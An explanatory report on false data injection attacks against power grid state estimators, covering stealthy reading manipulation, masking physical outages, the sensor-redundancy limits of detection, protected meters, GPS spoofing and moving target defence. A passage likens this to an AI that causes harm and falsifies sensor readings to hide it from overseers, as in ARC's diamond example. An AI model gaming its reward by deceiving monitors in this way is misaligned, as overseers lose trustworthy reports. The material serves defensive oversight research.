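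Suppose the third meter in the example really reports twice the quantity, so the honest readings are 10, 10 and 20. A tamperer who doesn't know this adds 3 to each and sends 13, 13 and 23. The best-fitting value is then 12, the residuals are 1, 1 and −1, and J is 300, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99. If the tamperer had added only 0.1 to each reading, J would have risen by about 0.3 on average, so small changes can go unnoticed even when the tamperer's model is poor.

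*Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reports earlier work in which false data were more likely to go undetected when the attacker had a more accurate model of the grid. The model need not cover the whole grid. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the layout and readings of only a small area and can alter every reading inside it.

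Keeping the model secret may only delay attackers. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* that attackers can acquire the knowledge they need through long observation. They cite the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, whose perpetrators spent months gathering operational details.

#### Whether a false state would do any damage

A wrong estimate does physical harm only when people or software act on it. Control-room software, for example, uses the estimate to decide how much each generator should produce. False data can make demand appear to have moved from one place to another without changing the total. A busy line may then appear to have spare capacity, so the software sends more power through it. In simulations on a 24-bus grid, Liang and colleagues found that even moderate changes in apparent demand could overload lines this way.

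Sankar and Kosut later worked on a more realistic test, in which the danger mostly disappeared. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a 2,000-bus grid laid out over Texas. The software followed the usual rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one component, which leaves spare capacity on the lines. The earlier kind of attack caused no overloads. Even an attacker assumed to know every detail of the control-room software caused none while the rest of the grid was working.

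However, this stronger attacker could make the grid insecure. For 8 of the 25 lines and transformers the researchers targeted, the false data led the software to choose generator settings that would cause an overload if one particular other component failed. Most of these overloads were below 10%. One example required false states at 250 buses and control over the meters across more than 800 buses, almost half the grid.

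In *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*, Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021) describe one such case. The operator's screen showed a secure grid, but five overloads were possible if the wrong component failed, the worst at 112% of the line's limit. The researchers concluded that cautious operation protects a grid, even though it was not designed for that purpose, but that a sufficiently well-informed attacker can still put the grid at risk without the operator knowing.

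They also describe a check that uses past demand records instead of residuals. For small groups of neighbouring customers, it compares the demand implied by the estimated state with those records and raises an alarm if nothing similar has happened before. This can catch a false state that satisfies every circuit equation but that the grid has never been in. In simulations on the Texas grid, the check detected nearly all false data that would have caused a significant overload. It needs untampered records, though, and demand that follows familiar patterns.

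#### Has it happened?

Chu and colleagues cite the Stuxnet malware found in Iran and the cyber-attacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine as evidence that the threat to grids is real. They report no case in which coordinated false readings deceived a working state estimator, and neither do Liu and colleagues or Teixeira and colleagues, whose results come from simulated grids. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful attempt would not set off the residual alarm.

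In the Ukrainian case, the attackers used cruder methods than false readings. According to *Verifiable Failure Localization in Smart Grid under Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2021), they opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to 225,000 people, while jamming phone lines and wiping servers so that the operators would not know what was happening. Operators who lose their phones and servers at least know that something is wrong, whereas consistent false readings would have made the grid look normal.

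### Hiding a real outage

In the attacks that Liu and colleagues studied, the grid is unharmed at first and only the readings are false. In a coordinated cyber-physical attack, the attacker also damages or disconnects part of the grid and sends false data to hide this. *CCPA* (2017) describes this masking as the key feature of the attacks, and warns that they could cause power outages and perhaps cascading failures. When a line goes out of service, its power moves to the remaining lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects, the rest have to carry even more. An operator who knew about the first outage could adjust the generators before a second line overloaded.

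Suppose two identical lines carry 100 megawatts between the same two buses, 50 on each. An attacker disconnects one, and the other now carries all 100. If the operators still believe that both lines are in service, accurate readings of 0 and 100 will set off the alarm, because identical lines between the same buses should carry equal power. False readings of 50 and 50 would fit, and the operators would see two lightly loaded lines instead of one carrying the full 100.

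The mathematics is close to the a = Hc result, except that after a hidden outage the untampered readings no longer fit the control room's model. The false data must therefore restore the fit, whereas in the earlier case they only had to preserve it. The altered readings must match what the undamaged grid could produce, so that z + a = Hx′ for some state x′, apart from noise.

Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor (2020), in *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory*, use a particular version of this condition. Let Hₚ be the measurement model after the outage and xₚ the new state. The honest readings are Hₚxₚ plus noise, while the control room still uses H. The false data that hide the outage are

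a = (H − Hₚ)xₚ

Adding these to the untampered readings gives Hxₚ plus the same noise, which is what the undamaged grid would produce in that state. The angle estimates remain as accurate as ever, but the operator gets the grid's layout wrong because the missing line still appears to be carrying power.

If the attacker disconnects a single line, the false data depend on that line's reactance and on the angle difference between its ends after the outage. The attacker has to know both accurately. Reactance determines how much power a line carries for a given angle difference. Lakshminarayana and colleagues propose changing line reactances on purpose so that the attacker's knowledge becomes outdated.

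Attackers can also hide an outage by replaying old readings. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024) describes attackers who use normal readings from an earlier time to cover up physical damage. These readings fit the model automatically because uncompromised meters once produced them, so the attacker doesn't need to know H. But the attacker does have to replay readings for enough meters that the remaining live readings don't contradict them.

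False readings can help an attacker even when they don't completely mask a problem. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023) examined an attack in which the power entering at two buses fell almost to zero, while the falsified readings continued to show 691 kilowatts at one and 1.47 megawatts at the other. The operator could still see that something was wrong, but would have trouble locating the cause and might cut off customers at another bus in response. In the simulations in *Local Cyber-Physical Attack for Masking Line Outage and Topology Attack* (2018), the attack hid a real outage by making a different line appear to have failed, so the operator knew about an outage but looked for it in the wrong place.

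These attacks are the closest grid case to an AI that causes a bad outcome and conceals it. The robot on ARC's grid does much the same when it lets the diamond be stolen and falsifies all three readings. In both cases, the readings have to look as they would if the harmful event had never happened.

The objection that a grid attacker could do more damage without false data is much weaker for an AI. Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can physically disconnect lines could shut down the grid by disconnecting several. Teixeira and colleagues thought that anyone with the resources their test assumed could probably do worse things. But an AI rewarded for good readings gains nothing from a visible outage, because its reward depends on how the readings look, whatever has actually happened. An AI that runs the building may already know the layout that an outside attacker would need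 months to learn, although it may not be able to alter every sensor.

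## How many sensors must stay honest

An overseer who suspects false readings may want to detect that something is wrong, locate the false readings, or recover the true state despite them. Detection is enough for the owner of a vault, who can respond to an alarm by going to look at the pedestal. A control room can't halt the grid while somebody inspects the meters, so it also needs a trustworthy estimate of the state.

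Detecting tampering and locating the false sensor require different numbers of honest sensors. In the three-meter example, the true value is 10. If a tamperer makes one meter read 13, the disagreement raises an alarm, and an overseer who is sure that at most one meter is false can also locate it and recover the 10. But the readings would be the same if the true value were 13 and two meters read 3 too low. Locating the false meter therefore depends on an assumption about how many meters the tamperer can reach, and the readings can't confirm that assumption.

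If two of the three meters read 13, the overseer still gets an alarm but may blame the honest meter. If all three read 13, there is no alarm. The table gives the counts for other numbers of meters.

| Meters on one quantity | Most false readings the overseer can always detect | Most false readings the overseer can always locate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
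| 5 | 4 | 2 |

An overseer who can recover the true state can usually also locate the false readings, since they don't match it. Other evidence can let the overseer locate them without first recovering the state. If broken seals show that somebody opened two of the three meters, the third alone gives the value. But an operator may know that a critical meter is false and have no other reading to replace it.

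### From three meters to a network

The same counting works for a whole network. Let d be the smallest number of sensors whose loss would leave the state undetermined. Any two different states then give different readings at d or more sensors. Altering fewer than d sensors always makes the readings inconsistent, though noise may hide a small inconsistency. A tamperer who controls the right d sensors can make every reading fit a false state.

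According to Khokhlov's *A Matroid Theory Approach to Constructing the Sparse Attacks*, a set of meters can carry undetectable false data exactly when removing those meters would leave the state undetermined. Kosut and colleagues argued in *Malicious Data Attacks on the Smart Grid* (2011) that no detector can catch a carefully designed attack on such a set if nothing is known beforehand about the state, because the control room then has no reason to think the false state less likely than the true one.

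Recovering the true state tolerates about half as many false sensors as detecting tampering does. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that an overseer can always recover the state when q sensors are corrupted only if removing any 2q sensors would still leave enough to determine it. This means 2q must be less than d, the smallest number of sensors whose removal leaves the state undetermined.

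To prove this, suppose two states differ at only 2q sensors, and split those sensors into two groups of q. The overseer receives the same readings whether the first state is true and the tamperer makes the first group report the second state, or the second state is true and the tamperer makes the second group report the first. Both explanations involve q corrupted sensors, so the overseer has no reason to prefer either. The choice between 10 and 13 with three meters is an example.

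In all five power grids that Liu and colleagues studied, corrupting some set of four meters was enough to inject false data undetected, so d was at most 4. Under this rule, a single snapshot of readings could guarantee recovery from at most one corrupted meter, even on the 300-bus grid with 1,122 readings.

The total number of corrupted meters matters less than where they are. On the same grid, a tamperer could control more than 800 meters and still be unable to send stealthy false data, as long as the remaining honest readings determine the state. Once there are fewer honest readings than unknowns, stealthy false data must exist. According to Khokhlov, the operator can locate the false readings if they make up fewer than half of every critical group, which is a set of meters that leaves the state undetermined if all of them are lost, but not if only some are. The operator of a large grid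 can therefore locate many false readings scattered across it, but may be unable to locate two in the same small group.

Recovery may take too much computation even when it is possible in principle. The best method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Working out how many corrupted sensors a given system can tolerate is also hard. The direct method may require testing every subset of the sensors, and 40 sensors have about 1.1 trillion subsets.

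Fawzi and colleagues therefore use a faster method, picking the state that minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. For readings of 13, 10 and 10, this gives the median, 10, whereas least squares gives 11. The faster method can fail where the exhaustive search would succeed. It is guaranteed to work only if, for any two states, no set of q sensors accounts for half or more of the total difference in the readings.

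### What a record over time adds

So far, we have considered each set of readings on its own. Suppose a train has a speedometer and two independent position sensors. The speedometer reads zero, and both position sensors put the train at kilometre 10. Nothing else in this snapshot depends on speed, so any speedometer reading would be consistent with it. But if both position sensors put the train at kilometre 11 a minute later, the train must have averaged 60 kilometres an hour. A tamperer who wants the train to seem stationary now has to falsify all three sensors.

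A longer record doesn't reveal every false reading, however. If both position sensors always read 5 kilometres too far along, their readings stay consistent with each other and with the speedometer.

Fawzi and colleagues state their condition for systems like this, where the state changes by a known rule from one time step to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ

If two starting states differ by c, their readings differ by Hc at first, by HAc one step later, by HA²c after that, and so on. The overseer can recover the starting state despite q corrupted sensors if, for every nonzero c, more than 2q sensors show a difference at some point in the record. A longer record can help because a sensor that can't distinguish two states at first may do so later. Extending the record beyond n steps, where n is the number of unknowns, doesn't increase the number of corrupted sensors the overseer can tolerate.

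q must stay below half the number of sensors, however long the record. If the entries of A and H are drawn at random, the system reaches this limit with probability one. But the matrices of real networks aren't random, and many of their entries are exactly zero because most sensors respond to only a small part of the system. The result also assumes noiseless readings and a tamperer who controls the same sensors throughout.

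If a system falls short of the limit, Fawzi and colleagues show how to choose a control rule that lets it reach the limit, provided a local controller receives untampered readings and can steer the whole system. The controller's performance need not suffer much, because the engineer can still choose almost freely how quickly the system settles.

#### Tampering with the system as well as the sensors

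Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider attackers who can interfere with the machinery too. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x and the attacker applies interference u. The attack is undetectable if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

for some pair of starting states and at every time t. The interference must leave a record that an undisturbed system could have produced. For a monitor that looks at each snapshot separately, false readings only have to fit the circuit equations at each moment. For one that knows how the system evolves, they must also fit the laws of motion from one moment to the next. The factor of two returns here: an attack on k components that the monitor can't locate exists only if an undetectable attack on at most 2k components does.

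On a 14-bus grid, an attacker can get past a snapshot check by altering four meters. A monitor that uses a record of measurements over time can be much harder to deceive. Pasqualetti and colleagues assumed that one generator's rotor angle was measured correctly and let the attacker alter every other reading. The monitor could still detect any false data, because the generators influence one another and one rotor's movement eventually reveals the whole state. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) reports that an exact reading of one bus angle would work equally well.

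This result relies on an exact linear model without noise, and on the monitor knowing every change in generation and demand. In a real grid, the effect of a distant bus on one rotor would probably be too faint to detect. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attacker can also hide in noise by adding a signal with the same statistics as the noise.

The number of honest sensors can be misleading when an attacker also controls equipment, because the attacker may then need to falsify very few sensors. In one simulation, a monitor watched the angle and speed of one generator on a small grid while the attacker disturbed two buses elsewhere. The other two generators became unstable, but both readings stayed normal even though the attacker falsified neither. In another, an attacker stole water from a reservoir and adjusted a pump so that six of the seven pressure sensors didn't show the loss, which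 left only one to falsify.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, the monitor can't do better by injecting a test signal unknown to the attacker. The system is linear, so its response to the signal is added to everything else, and false data that were undetectable before remain so. Suppose the diamond is gone and the tamperer adds 20 grams to whatever ARC's pressure plate sends. When the overseer puts a 5-gram weight on the empty plate, the reported value rises from 20 to 25 grams, as expected.

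A test signal can still catch a tamperer who replays old readings, since those readings don't contain the system's response to the signal. The theorem also covers only signals added to a system whose equations stay the same, so it doesn't rule out tests that change the equations.

### Protecting some of the sensors

A protected sensor is one whose readings the tamperer is assumed unable to alter. In the three-meter example, protecting one meter is enough. If it reads 10 and the others read 13, the overseer knows that the true value is 10 and the other two readings are false. But the overseer has to take into account which meter is protected, since the usual procedure would discard that meter as the worst fit.

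In a network, let Hₛ be the rows of H that belong to the protected sensors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2012) explain that stealthy false data must then satisfy

Hₛc = 0

because the protected readings have to be the same in the false state as in the true one. If the protected sensors determine the whole state by themselves, the only solution is c = 0, which means no attack. If they don't, another solution exists, and a tamperer who controls all the other sensors can use it.

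Bobba and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has just enough sensors to determine the state, one for each unknown. The linear model of a grid with N buses has N − 1 unknown angles, so a 14-bus grid needs 13 protected meters and a 2,000-bus grid needs 1,999. They also considered verifying some of the angles independently instead of protecting meters.

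The choice of which meters to protect matters as much as the number. The three-bus network needs two protected meters. Protecting one meter on each of the two lines that meet at bus 1 determines both unknown angles. Protecting the meters at both ends of the line between buses 2 and 3 doesn't, because they measure the same flow. Both angles could rise by the same amount without changing either reading.

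A basic set has no redundancy. *Managing False Data Injection Attacks During Contingency of Secured Meters* (2019) proves that if the set is badly chosen, losing protection on a single meter can make the most dangerous attacks possible again. It proposes an algorithm that picks a better set, or a partial one when the operator can't protect every meter in a full set.

Cui and colleagues note that protected meters are expensive to install and maintain, so the protected set is usually small and many stealthy attacks remain possible. A more modest aim is to make attacks harder, so that an attacker must alter at least a chosen number of meters to change the estimate at any bus. Finding the smallest protected set that achieves this is difficult, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose even ten meters from a hundred. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*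 uses a faster method that avoids trying every combination. In the version Cui and colleagues describe, the software simulates attacks, adds the meter they alter most often to the protected set, and repeats until the target is met. The result is not always the smallest possible set.

Protected readings can also help locate tampering. In *Data Attack Isolation in Power Networks Using Secure Voltage Magnitude Measurements*, Sou and colleagues (2013) use them to isolate false data separately in each part of a grid, with about as much computation as ordinary bad-data detection.

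Securing a sensor protects only the path between the sensor and the overseer. A photograph placed in front of a perfectly secure camera would still deceive the overseer.

#### Phasor measurement units and their clocks

Engineers often propose phasor measurement units as the protected sensors. Unlike ordinary meters, these units measure voltage angles directly. Cui and colleagues note that the units' communication links are usually encrypted, and that operators can compare the units' readings across a grid in real time. The units cost more than ordinary meters, so most grids have them at only some buses.

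An angle describes the timing of an alternating voltage, so sensors at different places need a common clock, which they usually get from GPS satellites. On a 60-hertz grid, one cycle of 360 degrees takes about 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by 0.0216 degrees.

Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler (2012), in *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks*, tested what happens when the clock receives counterfeit satellite signals. A timing error of a few tens of microseconds was enough to exceed the industry standard's accuracy limit. A 30-microsecond error shifts the angle by about 0.65 degrees. On a line in the three-bus network, this changes the implied flow by 0.11, slightly more than the false readings in the earlier example. Encrypting the unit's messages doesn't help, because the angle is already wrong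 when the unit sends it. Units that share a clock would also all be wrong by the same amount.

In *Going Up Against Time*, the same researchers warn that spoofing could make an automatic control scheme disconnect a generator, which could start a cascade of failures. However, E&E News' *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks* reports that a US homeland security assessment found enough redundancy in the grid to withstand most GPS disruptions. The assessment still warned that spoofing several targets could cause significant outages and that growing reliance on phasor units could increase the risk. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026).

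*Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) points out that phasor units are vulnerable to compromised measurements as well as spoofing, and that a defence built on secure phasor units fails when attackers compromise those measurements.

### What the overseer already knows

Kosut assumes that nothing is known beforehand about the state, but overseers usually know something. In the simplest case, which Fawzi and colleagues mention, physics rules out some states. A tank can't hold a negative amount of water, so an overseer can reject any false state in which it does. More often, past experience makes some states unlikely without ruling them out.

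Suppose the quantity read by the three meters varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. A tamperer adds the same amount to every reading, so the residuals don't change. The overseer can still raise an alarm when the estimate falls outside a chosen range.

| Amount added to every reading | Alarms if the accepted range is 8 to 12 | Alarms if the accepted range is 7 to 13 |
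|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest readings) | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% |

The narrower range catches more tampering but has about 17 times as many false alarms. The false alarms also come in runs. If a heatwave pushes the true value to 12.5, the narrower check fails every time it runs until the weather changes. An operator who gets used to dismissing these alarms loses most of the benefit.

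Recent readings can narrow the range further. If the quantity normally moves by only 0.2 in an hour, a sudden jump of 1 is suspicious even though 11 is an ordinary value. But genuine emergencies also cause sudden jumps. When a line fails, the flows around it change at once, and the operator needs to trust the meters at that moment. *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* notes that a detector that looks for departures from the usual relationships between voltage angles may perform badly during a disturbance. A slow change is harder to detect because each new reading looks normal beside the last. If the detector keeps updating its estimate of the normal range, it may also learn from readings that are already false.

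Cui and colleagues discuss a related trade-off in methods that accumulate evidence over time. Waiting for more readings can make detection more reliable, but it also gives the false data more time to do harm.

*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) combines readings from secured sensors with the fact that neighbouring buses tend to have similar states. In simulations, using the locations of the secured sensors raised the probability of detection by up to 30% over earlier detectors that also relied on this similarity, at the same false alarm rate. This suggests that protected sensors can be useful even when there are too few of them to determine the state.

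These gains are smaller against a tamperer who knows what the overseer expects. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that attackers with detailed knowledge of a grid's layout can get past detectors that track its state over time, and that deliberately misleading inputs can defeat machine-learning detectors. A false state that resembles normal operation would pass the range check in the table, however many years of records the overseer used to set it.

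## Changing the physical system to expose false data

A tamperer who knows the measurement matrix H and controls enough meters can pass every test that only compares readings with one another. But the operator may be able to change H by changing the lines' electrical properties. False readings calculated for the old H may then conflict under the new one.

Morrow, Heine and colleagues (2012) applied this idea to power grids in *Topology Perturbation for Detecting Malicious Data Injection*. The operator makes a known change to the grid, measures what happens elsewhere, and treats an unexpected response as a sign of bad data, whether a fault or an attack caused it. An attacker who could predict the change could prepare for it, so the operator picks each change unpredictably from a large set of acceptable ones, called the "key space". They analysed the method in software on sample grids. Zhang,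 Deng and colleagues (2019) report in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* that, on a standard 14-bus grid, Morrow and colleagues found nearly 10,000 changes that kept the effect on power losses within 1%.

Later papers call this approach "moving target defence", a term from computer security, where defenders regularly change things like network addresses so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date.

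### How a line's reactance changes H

The operator makes the change with distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices, which are small and light enough to hang from a power line. They raise or lower the line's reactance on command from the control centre. Utilities install them to steer power away from congested lines and reduce losses. In one simulation that Zhang and colleagues cite, adjusting five lines of the 14-bus grid by up to 20% cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts. Studies of the defence usually assume that a device can change its line's reactance by 20% to 50%.

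In the three-bus network, the row of H for the meter on the line from bus 2 to bus 3 was (10, −10), where 10 is one divided by the line's reactance of 0.1. Raising the reactance by 20%, to 0.12, gives a new matrix, H′, in which this row is (8.33, −8.33). The rows for the total power entering at buses 2 and 3 also change, because those totals include the flow on this line.

False data built for the old grid have the form Hc. They leave the residuals unchanged in the new grid only if they also have the form H′c′ for some list c′. Otherwise, part of the false data appears in the residuals, where the usual tests can detect it.

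### The three meters after a change

Suppose the operator raises the third meter's gain from 1 to 1.2, so it reports 1.2 times the quantity. The true value is still 10, so the untampered readings are 10, 10 and 12. A tamperer who doesn't know about the change keeps adding 3 to each, which gives 13, 13 and 15. The first two meters now imply a value of 13 and the third implies 12.5. The best fit is 12.79, with residuals of 0.21, 0.21 and −0.35.

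Whether that raises the alarm depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, J is 20.9, well above the threshold of 5.99, and the chi-square test would catch the false data about 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, J is only 0.84, and the test would catch the same false data about 12% of the time, compared with the 5% of untampered readings that it flags by mistake.

| Change to the gains | What the tamperer does | Readings | J, noise 0.1 | J, noise 0.5 |
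|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third rises to 1.2 | Adds 3, 3, 3 | 13, 13, 15 | 20.9 | 0.84 |
| All rise to 1.2 | Adds 3, 3, 3 | 15, 15, 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Third rises to 1.2 | Adds 3, 3, 3.6 | 13, 13, 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third rises to 1.2 | Freezes every reading at 13 | 13, 13, 13 | 393 | 15.7 |

Raising all three gains equally exposes nothing, because the meters still agree with one another. A change that the tamperer knows about and allows for also exposes nothing, as in the third row. Frozen readings are much easier to catch than false data added to live readings, because the whole reading is out of date, not just the 3 that the tamperer added.

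An operator cannot tell from an alarm which readings to discard. In the first row of the table, the third meter has the largest normalised residual, so the usual procedure would discard it and give an estimate of 13. But an operator who suspects that the false data were built for the old gains can solve x + c = 13 and 1.2x + c = 15 to get x = 10 and c = 3. Zhang and colleagues show that this also works in a network, if no false data can fit both the old grid and the new one. The result is less precise than an ordinary estimate. With noise of 0.1, the recovered value would typically be off by about 0.6, and with noise of 0.5, by about 3, which is as large as the tampering.

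### How different the new matrix has to be

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning none can be made by combining the others. Placing H and H′ side by side gives the matrix [H H′], which has 2n columns, where n is the number of unknowns in the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without noise, a change exposes all false data built for H if and only if this matrix has rank 2n. Engineers call such a change complete.

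The three meters meet this condition because their two columns, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.2), are independent, so the rank is 2. The test still missed the false data 88% of the time when the noise was 0.5. The rank shows only whether false data leave a trace, which may be too small to detect.

The size of the part of the false data that reaches the residuals depends on the angle between the columns. Drawn as arrows, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.2) point in nearly the same direction, about 5 degrees apart. The false data (3, 3, 3) has a length of about 5.2, and multiplying that by the sine of the angle gives 0.46 for the part that reaches the residuals. Squaring this and dividing by the variance gives the J of 20.9 again.

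A network has many columns, so there are many directions to compare. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, proposed using the smallest principal angle, the smallest angle between any pattern of readings the old grid could produce and any pattern the new grid could produce:

cos θ = max |u · v|

where u and v are patterns of length one, u from the old grid and v from the new. Xu, Jaimoukha and Teng (2021), in *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids*, later proved what this angle guarantees. False data of size a, measured in units of the noise, add at least a² sin²θ to J, and the attack that adds exactly this much is the hardest to detect.

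The best angle is 90 degrees, which makes the old and new patterns orthogonal. Lakshminarayana and Yau prove that no false data built for H then stay hidden, and that no other change gives a higher probability of detecting them. With the three meters, this means changing the third gain to −2. The stale false data would then produce readings of 13, 13 and −17, the estimate would be exactly 10, and J would be 2,700.

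The original papers don't support the claim in Lakshminarayana and colleagues' 2024 survey that the rank condition and orthogonality are equivalent. Orthogonality guarantees full rank but isn't necessary for it, since a gain of 1.2 gives full rank at an angle of 5 degrees. A grid whose meters read line flows also can't achieve orthogonality. For any given set of angles, the flow on each line has the same sign before and after the change as long as the reactance stays positive, so the products in u · v can't always cancel.

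### Why few grids can be fully covered

A complete change needs at least 2n meters, because a matrix can't have more independent columns than it has rows. Most grids could meet this requirement by adding meters, but Zhang and colleagues show that a complete change also needs at least 2n lines. In the linear model, every reading is a line flow or a sum of line flows, so the rank of [H H′] can't exceed the number of lines. A second meter on the same line adds a row but doesn't raise the rank.

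The three-bus network has three lines and two unknown angles, which leaves it one line short of complete coverage. Its lines form a loop, and the angle differences around a loop must add up to zero. If the lines are identical, three false flows measured in the same direction around the loop pass the check if they add up to zero. Changing the reactances gives the flows different weights in that sum, which adds a second equation. Two equations can't determine three flows, so one pattern of false data still satisfies both. The tamperer would have to know the new reactances to find it, so a change can be useful even without complete coverage.

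Zhang and colleagues checked the 41 test grids that come with a standard software package and found only three with more than 2n lines, where n is one less than the number of buses. The 118-bus grid has 179 lines and would need 234. The 14-bus grid has 20 lines and would need 26, which leaves at least six independent patterns of false data that no single change can expose.

The grid's layout also matters. If a bus connects to the grid through a single line, falsifying its voltage angle changes the flow on that line alone. After the line's reactance changes, a different angle would produce the same false flow, so no reactance change can expose the tampering, and the tamperer doesn't need to know the new settings. The 14-bus grid has one such bus. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, false data aimed at it raised the alarm 5% of the time, the same as the false alarm rate.

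Every bus must also connect to at least one line that the operator changes, and the changes must differ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a bus has two lines and the operator alters both by 10%. False data aimed at that bus alone still go undetected, for the same reason that scaling all three gains together exposed nothing. Altering one line by 10% and the other by 4% removes the problem.

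Few operators would put a device on every line. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) cites a 48-bus system with devices on only 5 of its 65 lines, where the defence could detect 10.6% of attacks. The paper proposes making several changes one after another. For the three-bus loop, a second change of reactances adds a third equation, and then no pattern of false flows satisfies all three. In simulations on five grids with 6 to 118 buses, this method reached the highest coverage that each layout allows, whereas existing single-change methods did so only on the smallest grid. The result assumes that the tamperer sends the same false data throughout the sequence.

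### Detection rates and operating costs

Lakshminarayana and Yau simulated the 14-bus grid with devices on six lines, each able to change the line's reactance by up to 50%. They tried 1,000 random sets of false data, each about 8% of the size of the readings, and set the threshold so that only 0.05% of untampered readings would raise the alarm. When the reactance changes were chosen to be as effective as possible, 97% of the attacks had more than a 95% chance of being detected.

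Random changes did much worse. Of 500 that kept the extra cost within 2%, fewer than a tenth gave at least 90% of attacks a 90% chance of detection. In a four-bus example with two attacks, altering any single line by 20% exposed one attack through a clear residual but missed the other, which left none.

The 97% figure describes random false data, which seldom lie close to a pattern that fits both grids. It is little evidence of how well the change exposes a tamperer who targets the bus connected by a single line. Lakshminarayana and Yau report an angle of 0.44 radians, or about 25 degrees, for this change, which is puzzling. Some false data always fit both matrices on the 14-bus grid, and Xu and colleagues point out that the smallest principal angle is then zero whatever the operator does. The reported figure may be the largest principal angle, since the paper relies on an upper limit for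 the residual that holds for that angle. The detection rates came from direct simulation, so they don't depend on which angle was reported.

Xu and colleagues studied how detection depends on noise. They measured an attack's strength as the size of the false data divided by the typical size of the noise, taken over all the meters. On this scale, adding 3 to each of three meters has a strength of 30 when the noise is 0.1 and 6 when it is 0.5. They simulated grids with the full alternating-current equations and compared two ways of choosing the change, one that only maximizes the rank and one that maximizes the smallest nonzero angle. The table shows the average detection rates for random attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

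| Attack strength | 14-bus, by rank | 14-bus, by angle | 57-bus, by rank | 57-bus, by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 8.6% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| 7 to 10 | 14.4% | 41.2% | 15.2% | 39.2% |
| 10 to 15 | 27.5% | 63.1% | 23.7% | 55.9% |
| 15 to 20 | 43.4% | 87.5% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| 20 to 25 | 60.6% | 94.5% | 50.6% | 81.6% |

Choosing changes by angle rather than rank roughly doubled the detection rate in most of the reported results, but the weakest attacks still usually went undetected. The difference was larger for the hardest attack to detect. On a 6-bus grid that could be fully covered, changes chosen by rank flagged that attack barely more often than they flagged untampered readings. These results also come from favourable conditions, with devices on every line. When the researchers equipped only 7 of the 14-bus grid's 20 lines, detection fell markedly, and they needed larger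 changes to compensate.

The defence costs money because the operator has already set the reactances and generators to meet demand as cheaply as possible, so any other setting is likely to cost more. Lakshminarayana and Yau calculated this cost hour by hour, using New York demand records for one day in January 2016. At 6 p.m., giving 80% of attacks at least a 90% chance of detection added 0.96% to the cost of generation, and giving 90% of attacks that chance added 2.31%. The defence was cheaper when demand was low, because the lines had spare capacity and the generators could keep running as before.

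They compare the cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack comes. Earlier research found that undetected false data could raise generation costs by up to 28% on a similar grid. On those numbers alone, paying an extra 2.31% all the time would be worthwhile only if such attacks would otherwise be under way about 8% of the time. This estimate leaves out the chance that false data cause lines to disconnect, which could cost far more than wasted fuel.

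Wang and colleagues limit the extra power losses by using the security settings only briefly before returning to the economical ones. In their three-bus example, the economical setting loses 1.167 megawatts, and two published security settings lose 12% and 55% more. If the two together took up 5% of each cycle, average losses would rise by about 1.7%. However, false data that begin after the grid returns to its economical setting won't be tested against the full sequence of settings until the next cycle.

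### When to make the change, and how to keep it secret

An attacker who can watch the readings will eventually work out the new matrix, so each change protects the grid for a limited time. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite research in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings from a 14-bus grid to learn enough. If useful readings arrive every 5 to 10 seconds, collecting them takes between about 40 minutes and three hours. Lakshminarayana and Yau suggest changing the reactances every hour, which might be slightly too slow if the attacker needs only 40 minutes. More frequent changes are safer but disrupt the grid more. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle, at least for small grids. Xu and colleagues needed about nine seconds on a laptop to choose a change for the 57-bus grid.

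The commands should be fairly easy to protect. The control room sends them to a few devices perhaps once an hour, and a short delay does no harm. Lakshminarayana and Yau therefore assume that the control room can encrypt the commands, even where encrypting every meter reading would be impractical.

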